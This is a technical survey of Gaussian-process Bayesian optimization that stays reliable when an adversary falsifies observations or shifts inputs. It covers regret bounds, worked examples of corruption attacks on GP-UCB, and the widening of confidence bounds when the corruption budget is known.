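# Bayesian optimization robust to corrupted observations and adversarially perturbed inputs

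## Gaussian-process optimization and the two places an adversary can act

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the maximum of an unknown function when every evaluation takes time or money. It fits a probability model, usually a Gaussian process, to the evaluations so far, and uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to choose where to evaluate next. Engineers use it to tune machine-learning systems and robot controllers, and chemists use it to search for new designs. The standard theory assumes that errors in the evaluations are random and average to zero. Since 2018, a smaller literature has added an adversary who may falsify the returned evaluation values or move the input the optimizer chose. False values also worry AI developers, who train reward models (models that score a system's outputs) on human judgments that may be careless or dishonest.

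### Black-box search and regret

Let $f$ be an unknown function on a domain $D$, a bounded region of $d$-dimensional space. In round $t$ the learner, meaning the person or program that picks the queries, chooses an input $x_t$ and observes

$$y_t = f(x_t) + z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is random noise with mean zero. The function is a black box: the learner has no formula for it and no gradients, only these noisy values. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the example of finding the hottest place in a building by switching on temperature sensors one at a time. Here $D$ is the set of sensor locations and $f(x)$ is the temperature at $x$. Each activation drains a battery, so a good method finds the hot spot with few readings.

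Theorists measure failure by regret. If $f$ is largest at $x^*$, the cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(f(x^*) - f(x_t)\big),$$

and the simple regret is $f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}_T)$, where $\hat{x}_T$ is the input that the learner recommends at the end. Cumulative regret suits problems where every query has consequences, such as choosing which advertisement to show to real visitors. Simple regret suits a series of experiments whose only product is the final recommendation. The learner never observes either quantity, since both depend on the unknown maximum. A useful algorithm has cumulative regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. The best input queried so far is at least as good as the average one, so a bound on cumulative regret also limits how far the search can be from the maximum.

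### Kernels and the Gaussian-process update

A Gaussian process (GP) assigns random values to all inputs in such a way that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Before any data arrive the mean is normally zero everywhere, and the kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. Where the kernel is large, an observation at $x$ reveals a lot about $f(x')$. Three kernels recur in this literature:

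$$k_{\text{lin}}(x,x') = x^\top x', \qquad k_{\text{SE}}(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big), \qquad k_{\text{Mat}}(x,x') = \frac{2^{1-\nu}}{\Gamma(\nu)}\, r^{\nu} J_\nu(r),$$

with $r = \sqrt{2\nu}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert/l$, $\Gamma$ the gamma function and $J_\nu$ a modified Bessel function. The linear kernel describes linear functions. Under the squared exponential (SE) kernel, random functions are smooth to every order, and the length-scale $l$ sets how far apart two inputs must lie before their values become nearly unrelated. The Matérn kernel has an extra smoothness parameter $\nu$. At $\nu = 1/2$ its random functions have a derivative almost nowhere, and as $\nu$ grows it approaches the SE kernel.

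After $t$ observations the model is again a GP. Write $K_t$ for the matrix of kernel values between the queried inputs, $k_t(x)$ for the vector of kernel values between $x$ and those inputs, and $\mathbf{y}_t$ for the vector of observations. The updated mean and variance are

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

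The number $\lambda$ is the noise variance the model assumes, which need not equal the true noise variance $\sigma^2$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the influence of each observation on the model. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020) point out in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that this generally helps against false values, until $\lambda$ is so large that the observations hardly change the model.

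The simplest case can be done by hand. Take one input $x$ with prior variance $k(x,x)=1$ and query it $n$ times. Every entry of $K_n$ is then 1, and so is every entry of $k_n(x)$. Multiplying the all-ones vector by $K_n + \lambda I$ gives the same vector scaled by $n+\lambda$, so the inverse matrix scales it by $1/(n+\lambda)$. Substituting into the formulas gives

$$\mu_n(x) = \frac{y_1+\dots+y_n}{n+\lambda}, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x) = 1-\frac{n}{n+\lambda} = \frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}.$$

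With $\lambda=1$, the variance falls from 1 to 1/2 after one query, 1/3 after two and 1/100 after ninety-nine, when the standard deviation is 0.1. The mean is the average of the observations, pulled slightly toward zero. The same queries also reduce the variance at an unqueried neighbouring input $x'$. If $x'$ has prior variance 1 and $k(x,x')=\rho$, its variance falls to $1-\rho^2 n/(n+\lambda)$.

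The posterior mean depends on the observed values, but the posterior variance depends only on where the learner queried and how often. A corrupted observation at $x$ therefore shifts the prediction at $x$ and nearby points, while reducing the model's uncertainty as much as an uncorrupted one would.

### The norm bound on the unknown function

No method can promise anything about a completely arbitrary $f$, which might have a spike between any two queries. The usual restriction uses the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. This space contains every weighted sum $\sum_i a_i k(x_i,\cdot)$, together with the limits of such sums, and the squared norm of a sum is $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j)$. The theory assumes that $f$ belongs to the space and that its norm $\lVert f\rVert_k$ is at most $B$. For the linear kernel, $f(x) = w^\top x$ and the norm is the length of $w$, so $B$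 limits the slope. For a kernel with $k(x,x)=1$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le B\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}.$$

Two inputs with a kernel value near 1 must have similar function values, and $B$ sets how similar.

An alternative is to assume that $f$ is a random draw from the GP. Srinivas and colleagues note that a draw from a GP with one of the usual kernels has infinite RKHS norm with probability one, so neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Assuming a random draw also permits better rates. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ in that setting. Most guarantees against adversaries use the RKHS assumption, which suits them because it covers every function within the norm bound, including the worst case.

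### Confidence bounds, information gain and GP-UCB

Under the norm bound, with honest observations, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all inputs and all rounds at once:

$$|f(x)-\mu_{t-1}(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x), \qquad \beta_t = B + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

The upper confidence bound (UCB) is $\mu_{t-1}(x)+\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, and the lower confidence bound (LCB) is $\mu_{t-1}(x)-\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. Some papers write the multiplier $\beta_t$ as $\sqrt{\beta_t}$. In the multiplier, the term $B$ accounts for the pull toward zero seen in the hand calculation, and the other term accounts for noise. With $B=1$, $\sigma=0.5$, $\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_{t-1}=5$, the multiplier is about 3, so the value at an input with posterior standard deviation 0.1 is known to within 0.3.

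The quantity $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain,

$$\gamma_T = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \tfrac12 \ln\det\big(I+\lambda^{-1}K_T\big).$$

The maximum information gain is the most information that $T$ observations can provide about the function under the model. A particular sequence of queries provides $\tfrac12\sum_t \ln\big(1+\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)/\lambda\big)$, so a query contributes more where the posterior variance $\sigma_{t-1}^2$ is larger. With $\lambda=1$ and a prior variance of 1, querying one input 99 times yields $\tfrac12\ln 100$, about 2.3. Spreading the queries out yields more, by an amount that depends on the kernel.

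For the linear kernel, Srinivas and colleagues showed that $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $d\log T$. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) showed that, up to constant factors, it grows as $(\log T)^{d+1}/(\log\log T)^d$ for SE and $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ for Matérn. The 2009 bound for Matérn had the larger exponent $d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))$. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) reduced it to $d/(2\nu+d)$, up to logarithms, but relied on a property of the kernel's eigenfunctions that, to the knowledge of Janz and colleagues, nobody has verified for either kernel. In two dimensions with $\nu=5/2$, the exponent fell from 6/11 to 2/7. Several of the papers on adversaries quote the 2009 bounds, but their theorems are stated in terms of $\gamma_T$, so the sharper rates can replace the old ones.

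GP-UCB, the algorithm that Srinivas and colleagues introduced, queries the input with the highest upper confidence bound in every round. Such an input has either a high predicted value or a large uncertainty, so the rule mixes exploiting with exploring. Its regret proof is short, and most of the robust algorithms reuse it. When the confidence bounds hold, $f(x^*)$ is at most the UCB of $x^*$, which is at most the UCB of $x_t$, because the algorithm chose $x_t$. Meanwhile $f(x_t)$ is at least the LCB of $x_t$. The regret of round $t$ is therefore at most the gap between the two bounds at $x_t$, which is $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. The standard deviations cannot stay large for long, and for $\lambda\ge 1$ their sum satisfies $\sum_t \sigma_{t-1}(x_t)\le\sqrt{4\lambda T\gamma_T}$. Since $\beta_t$ never decreases,

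$$R_T \le 2\beta_T\sqrt{4\lambda T\gamma_T},$$

which for fixed $\lambda$ grows like $B\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$. To bound simple regret, the learner recommends the queried input whose LCB was highest at the time of its query, and the regret of that input is at most the average of the same round-by-round bounds.

| Kernel | Growth of $\gamma_T$ | GP-UCB bound, $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ |
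|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{T}\,\log T$ | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ |
| SE | $(\log T)^{d+1}/(\log\log T)^d$ | $\sqrt{T}$ times the same factor | $\sqrt{T}$ times its square root |
| Matérn | $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ | $T^{1/2+d/(2\nu+d)}$ | $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$ |

The table treats the dimension $d$ as fixed. The GP-UCB bound for the Matérn kernel is informative only if $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, which requires $d<2\nu$. In the two-dimensional example, the bound is $T^{11/14}$. With the 2009 exponent, it would have exceeded $T$ and been uninformative.

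Other algorithms achieve the rates in the last column up to logarithmic factors, and little improvement is possible. *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) proves that every algorithm has worst-case regret of order at least $\sqrt{T\gamma_T/\log T}$, for any non-constant continuous kernel on a closed and bounded domain. So $\gamma_T$ measures the difficulty of the problem itself.

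The extra $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ in the GP-UCB bound comes from the multiplier $\beta_T$, which is large because each query depends on earlier noise. If the learner fixed its queries independently of the noise, a multiplier that grows only logarithmically would be enough, under suitable conditions on the kernel. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) showed in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that the $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ is sometimes unavoidable for adaptive queries. They built a two-dimensional kernel and a rule for choosing queries under which the error at one fixed input reaches the full width, up to a constant factor, with probability at least 6/11. It is still unknown whether the multiplier can shrink for the SE and Matérn kernels. The theoretical widths are cautious in practice. Srinivas and colleagues got better results on simulated functions after dividing their $\beta_t$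 (the square of the multiplier here) by five.

### False values: output corruption

Under output corruption the learner queries $x_t$ as before but receives

$$\tilde{y}_t = f(x_t) + z_t + c_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}|c_t|\le C.$$

The adversary chooses $c_t$, and the learner sees only the total. The corruption budget $C$ has the same units as $f$. With $C=10$, the adversary can falsify ten readings by 1 each, or a thousand readings by 0.01 each. With $C=0$, the problem is the standard one. If $C$ grew in proportion to $T$, the adversary could add a constant bias to every reading. That case needs a different treatment, as does a limit on the number of false readings but not on the size of their errors.

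The standard theory of Srinivas and colleagues allows the noise distribution to depend on everything that has happened so far, provided that the noise is bounded and has mean zero given the past. The zero mean lets errors cancel, but the corruption $c_t$ need not satisfy this condition. An adversary can give every $c_t$ the same sign, target inputs near the maximum, and use the whole corruption budget in the early rounds, when the model has few other observations. The multiplier $\beta_t$ does not account for this, so the true function can leave the confidence bounds.

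Repeated queries reduce the effect of a fixed corruption budget faster than they reduce the effect of noise. If the learner queries the same input $n$ times, the hand calculation shows that the adversary can move the posterior mean there by at most $C/(n+\lambda)$, while the error from noise shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A learner that kept querying the right input would soon make the effect of the corruption negligible. However, GP-UCB returns only to inputs that look promising, and the adversary can influence which inputs look promising.

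How much damage an adversary can do with a given budget also depends on what it knows. In the 2020 model of Bogunovic and colleagues, the adversary knows the true function, all past queries and their uncorrupted observations. In each round, the learner announces a probability distribution over inputs, the adversary chooses a corruption $c_t(x)$ for every possible input, and the learner then draws $x_t$. The largest corruption in each round, $\max_x|c_t(x)|$, counts against the budget whether or not the learner draws that input. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes a stronger adversary, who sees $x_t$ before choosing $c_t$ and whose budget is reduced only by the corruption the learner receives.

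Whether the adversary acts before or after the learner chooses its next query makes no difference for a deterministic algorithm such as GP-UCB, because an adversary who knows the history can work out that query in advance. The order does matter if the learner randomizes. For example, if the learner tosses a coin to choose between two inputs and the adversary wants to corrupt readings of one of them, an adversary who must commit before the toss uses some of its corruption budget every round, and on average wastes half of it on rounds when the learner picks the other input. An adversary who acts after the toss avoids this waste.

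Bogunovic and colleagues (2022) describe a result of Kirschner and Krause for a still weaker adversary, whose corruptions cannot depend on the chosen input. Against this adversary, the learner can keep its regret sublinear even when the total corruption $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, as long as each round's corruption stays below a constant. A bound in terms of $C$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which adversary it covers.

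Regret under corruption still refers to the true function $f$. A hacked sensor that reports 40 degrees does not warm the room, and the person looking for the hot spot gains nothing from a false reading, however high. One could instead score the learner on the corrupted values $f(x)+c_t(x)$, but this would change little. Comparing the queries with $x^*$ on corrupted values gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f(x^*)+c_t(x^*)-f(x_t)-c_t(x_t)\Big) = R_T + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c_t(x^*)-c_t(x_t)\big).$$

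Each term of the last sum is at most $2\max_x|c_t(x)|$ in absolute value, so the sum is at most $2C$. The bound is still $2C$ if the comparison input is the one that is best on the corrupted totals. The 2020 paper argues that no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to $C$, so the choice of definition changes constants but not rates.

### Shifted inputs: input perturbation

The other attack changes the recommended input and leaves the observations with only ordinary noise. Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, consider a learner who recommends an input $x$ after $T$ rounds, which an adversary then replaces with $x+\delta$. The new input must stay inside the domain and within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The learner knows $\varepsilon$ and how to measure the distance. The adversary sees the recommendation and picks the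 worst shift for the true function, so it has in effect full knowledge of $f$. The same problem can arise without an adversary, as when a robot designer tunes a controller in simulation and then runs it on a slightly different machine.

A good recommendation now has to solve a max-min problem, and the regret changes to match:

$$x^*_\varepsilon \in \arg\max_{x\in D}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta), \qquad r_\varepsilon(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} f(x^*_\varepsilon+\delta) - \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta).$$

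Suppose $f$ has a narrow peak of height 1 that drops to 0.2 at distance $\varepsilon$, and a broad peak of height 0.7 that drops only to 0.6. The narrow peak has simple regret zero and $\varepsilon$-regret 0.4. The broad peak has simple regret 0.3 and $\varepsilon$-regret zero. GP-UCB favors the narrow peak, and more data only reinforce that choice. Its confidence bounds are valid, but it maximizes $f$ itself instead of the worst value of $f$ within distance $\varepsilon$. Under output corruption, the goal is still to maximize $f$, but the observations are unreliable, so a remedy for one attack does not carry over to the other.

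One also cannot treat a shifted input as a false reading and count it against the budget $C$. If an adversary shifts every query by up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$ length-scales under the SE kernel, the kernel value between $x$ and $x+\delta$ can fall to about 0.956, and the inequality from the norm bound allows the function value to change by about $0.3B$ in each round. Over $T$ rounds these errors can add up to about $0.3BT$, which eventually exceeds any fixed $C$. Conversely, a falsified reading can be larger than any value that $f$ takes near $x_t$, so no small shift of the input could have produced it.

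## How corrupted observations mislead a standard optimizer

GP-UCB can lose the true maximum after a handful of false readings. The posterior mean is linear in the observations, so corruption simply adds a term to it:

$$\tilde\mu_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{c}_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the mean that uncorrupted readings would have given, and $\mathbf{c}_t$ is the list of corruptions so far. The kernel vector $k_t(x)$ spreads each corruption to every input that the kernel relates to the corrupted query. The corruptions do not change the posterior standard deviation.

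### Losing a peak in three readings

This example uses the SE kernel with $\lambda=0.01$ and a multiplier of 2, and it ignores noise. The true function has a peak of height 1 at $x^*$, with the same shape as the kernel, and a second peak of height 0.9 many length-scales away. The learner first queries two inputs, half a length-scale on either side of $x^*$, where the true value is 0.88. The adversary lowers both readings by 0.33, to 0.55. The learner then queries $x^*$, and the adversary lowers that reading from 1 to 0.67.

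| Readings near $x^*$ | Mean at $x^*$ | Standard deviation at $x^*$ | UCB at $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, honest | 0.96 | 0.19 | 1.35 |
| Two, lowered | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Three, honest | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.17 |
| Three, lowered | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

After two false readings, the upper bound at $x^*$ is already below the true value of 1, although the learner has not yet queried $x^*$. The predicted mean there has dropped by 0.36, slightly more than the adversary subtracted from either reading. After the third false reading, every input between the two outer queries has an upper bound below 0.9, while uncorrupted readings at the second peak keep the upper bound there above 0.9. The learner therefore settles on the second peak and incurs a regret of 0.1 in every later round, so a total corruption of 1 causes linear regret.

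This example keeps the multiplier fixed. In the theoretical version of GP-UCB, the multiplier grows slowly, so the learner occasionally returns to $x^*$ and the adversary must lower another reading. After $n$ lowered readings at $x^*$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. The learner returns only while $\beta_t\sqrt{\lambda/n}$ exceeds 0.23, the gap between 0.9 and 0.67, so the adversary needs about $\beta_t^2\lambda/0.23^2$ lowered readings. With a multiplier of 10, the adversary needs 18 readings and a total corruption of 6. If the corruption budget runs out while the multiplier is still growing, the learner eventually returns, gets uncorrupted readings and recovers. A fixed budget can therefore cause linear regret up to some horizon, which can be very long because the multiplier grows so slowly.

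The small $\lambda$ also helps the adversary. With $\lambda=1$, one reading lowered by a third would shift the mean at the queried input by only a sixth, and the standard deviation there would still be 0.71. Bogunovic and colleagues therefore warn against the usual practice of setting $\lambda$ to the true noise variance when the noise is small.

Their 2020 paper illustrates the failure with a function that has a global maximum and a lower local one. The adversary subtracts a third of the maximum value from every reading in a region around the global maximum, until it has used up a total budget of 3.5. If the maximum were 1, that budget would cover about ten readings. GP-UCB abandons the region early and queries only around the lower peak for the rest of the 50 rounds. A version that allows for the corruption keeps the region as a candidate and finds the maximum once the budget is gone.

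### Why correlation helps the adversary, and when it does not

Much of the earlier work on corrupted observations concerns independent arms, a finite list of options where a reading of one gives no information about the others. In that setting, two false readings of other options would not have changed the estimate for $x^*$, and the learner would still have had to try it. An adversary can hide a good option only by corrupting readings of that option. On a continuous domain, the learner cannot query every input, so it has to rely on correlation between inputs. That correlation also lets a few false readings lower the estimates for infinitely many good inputs.

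Correlation between arms can also hinder the adversary. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies an adversary who wants the learner to pick one target arm in nearly every round, while changing the rewards by a total amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. If the arms are independent, the adversary can always do this by lowering the readings of all other arms and leaving the target's unchanged. If rewards are linear, it can be impossible. In the paper's example, the arms are $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$, and the true parameter is $(1,1)$, so the rewards are 1, 3 and 1. Suppose the target is the first arm. If the learner picks it in nearly every round, the mostly uncorrupted readings fix the second coordinate of the estimated parameter at about 1. The estimated rewards of the other two arms then add up to about 4, whatever the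 first coordinate is. At least one of them is therefore about 2 or more, so the target cannot have the highest estimated reward. Without the third arm, the attack works because the adversary can imitate the parameter $(-2,1)$, which gives the second arm a reward of 0 and keeps the target's at 1.

This protection applies only to a particular target, so the learner can still suffer linear regret. In the same three-arm problem, the adversary can instead promote the third arm. The parameter $(-0.5, 0.25)$ leaves the third arm's reward at 1 and gives the other two arms 0.25 and 0. A learner who settles on the third arm incurs regret of 2 per round.

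### Attacks that imitate another function

*Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (Han and Scarlett, 2021) extended this approach to Gaussian processes. The attacker picks a target region of the domain and a false function $\tilde f$ whose maximum lies in that region. Whenever the learner queries $x_t$, the attacker adds $c_t=\tilde f(x_t)-f(x_t)$ to the reading, so the learner receives exactly the data that $\tilde f$ would have produced. The attacker has to know each query before corrupting it, and some of the attacks also require knowing $f$.

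Their main theorem puts three conditions on $\tilde f$, for some margin $\Delta>0$:

- every input whose value is within $\Delta$ of the maximum of $\tilde f$ lies in the target region, and $\tilde f=f$ there;
- $|f(x)-\tilde f(x)|\le B_0$ for all $x$;
- $\lVert\tilde f\rVert_k\le B$.

Suppose that, on uncorrupted data, the algorithm makes at most $N_0$ queries that fall more than $\Delta$ below the maximum. Then the attack drives all but a vanishing fraction of the queries into the target region, with total corruption of at most $B_0N_0$. This is because $\tilde f$ satisfies the norm bound, so the algorithm's guarantee applies to it, and at most $N_0$ queries miss the near-optimal inputs of $\tilde f$. The attacker changes the observation at each of those queries by at most $B_0$. All other queries land where $\tilde f=f$, so the attacker leaves their observations unchanged. If every input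 in the target region is worse than $x^*$ by some fixed amount, the regret is linear.

For GP-UCB, $N_0$ is the largest $N$ that satisfies

$$N \le \frac{8}{\lambda\ln(1+1/\lambda)}\cdot\frac{\gamma_N\,\beta_T^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

This formula has the same $\beta^2$ as the three-reading example, with an extra factor $\gamma_N$ for the whole domain. For the Matérn kernel, substituting the growth rate of $\gamma_T$ gives order $T^{d/(2\nu)}$ at fixed $\Delta$. In two dimensions with $\nu=5/2$ that is $T^{2/5}$, a vanishing share of the rounds. The constants are large, though. With $\lambda=1$, $\Delta=0.2$, $\gamma_N=5$ and a multiplier of 3, the formula allows about 13,000 queries, far more than the attacks require in practice.

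Under this theorem, an algorithm with a stronger guarantee on uncorrupted data can be attacked with a smaller budget, because it makes fewer queries that the attacker has to corrupt. Han and Scarlett also considered an elimination algorithm, which discards every input whose upper bound is below the best lower bound and queries the most uncertain of the rest. For smooth enough kernels, the sufficient budget against it does not grow with $T$, because once false readings have made the algorithm discard the true maximum, it never queries it again.

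This trade-off also applies to algorithms other than GP-UCB. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that any algorithm which guarantees regret at most $R$ without corruption can suffer linear regret once the budget reaches $2R$, even with two arms and linear rewards. The best possible $R$ is of order $\sqrt T$, so a budget of that order can force linear regret on any algorithm that is near-optimal on uncorrupted data. For linear rewards in $d$ dimensions, *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that corruption of order $R/d$ is enough if the algorithm does not know the budget. Both results assume that the adversary sees the learner's choice before corrupting the observation. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that, for independent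 arms, an adversary who must commit before seeing the choice needs a budget proportional to $T$ to force linear regret.

Han and Scarlett construct $\tilde f$ in three ways. The subtraction attack sets $\tilde f=f-h$, where $h$ is a sum of smooth bumps that flatten the peaks outside the target region. Each bump is a shifted and scaled copy of

$$h_{\text{bump}}(x)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{-1}{1-\lVert x\rVert^2}\Big)\quad\text{for } \lVert x\rVert<1,\qquad 0 \text{ elsewhere}.$$

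Under the Matérn kernel, a bump of height $\eta$ and radius $w$ has a norm of order at most $\eta/w^{\nu}$, so the attacker can keep the norm small by using wide bumps. If $f$ and $h$ each have norm at most $B/2$, the triangle inequality gives $\lVert\tilde f\rVert_k\le B$ and the theorem can apply. The attacker must know $f$ well enough to place the bumps, which is hard in more than two dimensions.

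The clipping attack is easier to set up. Let $\tilde x^*$ be the best input in the target region. Then

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{inside the target region},\\ \min\{f(x),\,f(\tilde x^*)-\Delta\} & \text{outside it}.\end{cases}$$

Clipping leaves kinks and jumps in $\tilde f$, so the norm condition fails and the theorem does not apply. The attacker still needs to know $f$.

Aggressive subtraction doesn't require that knowledge. It lowers every reading outside the target region by the same amount $h_{\max}$, which must exceed $f(x^*)-f(\tilde x^*)$. In the two-peak example, with the target region around the lower peak, clipping with $\Delta=0.2$ caps values outside that region at 0.7. This lowers a reading at $x^*$ by 0.3 and leaves readings where $f$ is below 0.7 unchanged. Aggressive subtraction with $h_{\max}=0.3$ lowers both kinds of reading by 0.3.

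All three attacks work poorly if $f$ keeps rising outside the target region. A smooth $\tilde f$ cannot drop abruptly at the boundary, so the attacker must either leave the maximum outside or also change values inside the region, which uses corruption budget on queries there. Attacks sometimes succeed even when the theorem's sufficient conditions do not hold. The minimum corruption an attacker needs was an open question when Han and Scarlett wrote, even for linear functions.

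### What the attacks cost in experiments

Han and Scarlett ran GP-UCB with the Matérn-5/2 kernel on standard test functions of up to six dimensions, and on a simulated robot that pushes an object toward a goal. Searches lasted 100 rounds in one or two dimensions and 250 in the others. They tried each attack at 30 strengths, with ten runs per strength. They set no corruption budget, and recorded the share of queries that fell in the target region and the total corruption divided by the range of $f$.

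On most functions, some attack succeeded with total corruption of about the function's range or less, which over 100 rounds averages to at most about 1% of the range per reading. The learner had the advantage of kernel parameters fitted to $f$ in advance, but its multiplier, $\sqrt{0.5\ln(2t)}$, stayed below 1.8, much smaller than the theory prescribes. On Branin and Camelback, a successful attack caused no lasting regret, because the target region contained one of several equally good global maxima.

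Clipping usually needed the least total corruption, and aggressive subtraction worked well without any knowledge of $f$. Subtraction needed less than clipping on a bowl-shaped function with a single maximum, where the values rise as inputs move out of the target region. Han and Scarlett attribute this to clipping turning much of the domain into a plateau, which GP-UCB spends a long time exploring, while subtraction preserves the slope and lets GP-UCB rule out the area sooner. An attack that was too weak was often the worst choice for the attacker. With $\Delta=0$, clipping leaves the inputs outside the region looking as good as the target, so the learner keeps querying them and the attacker has to keep corrupting the observations.

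Smoother kernels were easier to attack, with SE the easiest, then Matérn-5/2, then Matérn-3/2, which is consistent with the role of $\gamma_N$ in the bound. Han and Scarlett also tried two simple defences, a larger multiplier and a larger $\lambda$. Both increased the amount of corruption the attacker needed, though the larger multiplier had only a small effect. The larger $\lambda$ helped more against the subtraction attack, whose few local changes can pass for noise, than against attacks that change the function over most of the domain.

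### The top-K and sign-flip tests

Later work also tests algorithms with two cruder attacks, which Bogunovic and colleagues (2022) adapted from the linear setting. The top-$K$ attack lowers the reading to $-1$ whenever the learner queries one of the $K$ best inputs still under consideration. The sign-flip attack replaces $f(x)$ with $-f(x)$ at every query. Both attacks require knowledge of $f$ and stop when the budget runs out.

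Bogunovic and colleagues ran GP-UCB for 50,000 rounds on a random function over a grid of 100 points, with a corruption budget of 50, an average of 0.001 per round. Clipping, aggressive subtraction and top-$K$ attacks with $K=3$ and $K=5$ all caused linear regret. On a robot-pushing task with a budget of 100, only the two top-$K$ attacks caused linear regret. Two robust algorithms withstood all of these attacks when the attacks began in the first round.

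The sign flip did not produce linear regret in either case, and Han and Scarlett's first condition may explain why. The function $-f$ is highest where $f$ is lowest. Unless $f$ is zero at that input, the two functions differ there, so the attacker must use some of its budget on every query after the learner settles on that input. The budget soon runs out, and uncorrupted observations then correct the error.

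The grid experiment barely tests the danger of correlation. Neighbouring grid points are at least two length-scales apart, so the kernel value between them is below 0.14 and the 100 inputs behave almost like independent arms. GP-UCB failed there because the attacker had enough budget to corrupt the few best inputs one by one.

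## Widening the confidence bounds when the corruption budget is known

A learner that knows the corruption budget $C$ can restore valid confidence bounds by adding a constant to the multiplier. Bogunovic and colleagues proved this in the 2020 paper that introduced corrupted observations to Gaussian-process optimization. The learner needs to know only how far the false readings could together have moved the posterior mean at each input, not which readings are false.

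### How far corruption can move the posterior mean

With $\mu_t$ again the mean from uncorrupted readings and $\tilde\mu_t$ the mean that the learner computes, the following holds for every input and every round:

$$|\tilde\mu_t(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sigma_t(x).$$

The learner can calculate the right-hand side, since corruption leaves $\sigma_t(x)$ unchanged.

The original proof uses operators on the RKHS, but ordinary vectors are enough. The posterior mean at $x$ is $w^\top\mathbf{y}_t$, where $w=(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x)$ contains the weight on each of the $t$ observations.

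1. Corruption shifts the prediction by $w^\top\mathbf{c}_t=\sum_i w_i c_i$.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\lVert w\rVert_2\lVert\mathbf{c}_t\rVert_2$ in absolute value. The length $\lVert\mathbf{c}_t\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}$ never exceeds $\sum_i|c_i|$, which is at most $C$. The shift is therefore at most $C\lVert w\rVert_2$.
3. Since $(K_t+\lambda I)w=k_t(x)$, the variance formula can be rewritten as
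$$\sigma_t^2(x)=\big(k(x,x)-2w^\top k_t(x)+w^\top K_t w\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$
The bracket is the squared RKHS norm of $k(x,\cdot)-\sum_i w_i k(x_i,\cdot)$, so it cannot be negative. Hence $\lVert w\rVert_2\le\sigma_t(x)/\sqrt\lambda$.
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives the lemma.

The proof uses nothing about the adversary except its budget. The lemma therefore holds whatever the adversary knows and whenever it spends the budget.

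The ordinary confidence bound applies to $\mu_{t-1}$, which the learner never sees. It covers queries chosen in any way from past observations, so it still holds when false readings have influenced where the learner queried. Adding the two errors gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all inputs and rounds,

$$|f(x)-\tilde\mu_{t-1}(x)| \le \Big(\beta_t+\frac{C}{\sqrt\lambda}\Big)\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

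In the earlier example of a peak lost after three false readings, $\lambda$ was 0.01 and the corruptions totaled 1, so widening the bounds raises the multiplier from 2 to 12. The false readings had lowered the mean at $x^*$ by 0.34, which is within the lemma's limit of about 0.9. The upper bound at $x^*$ rises from 0.83 to about 1.7, above the true value of 1, so the learner keeps the peak as a candidate.

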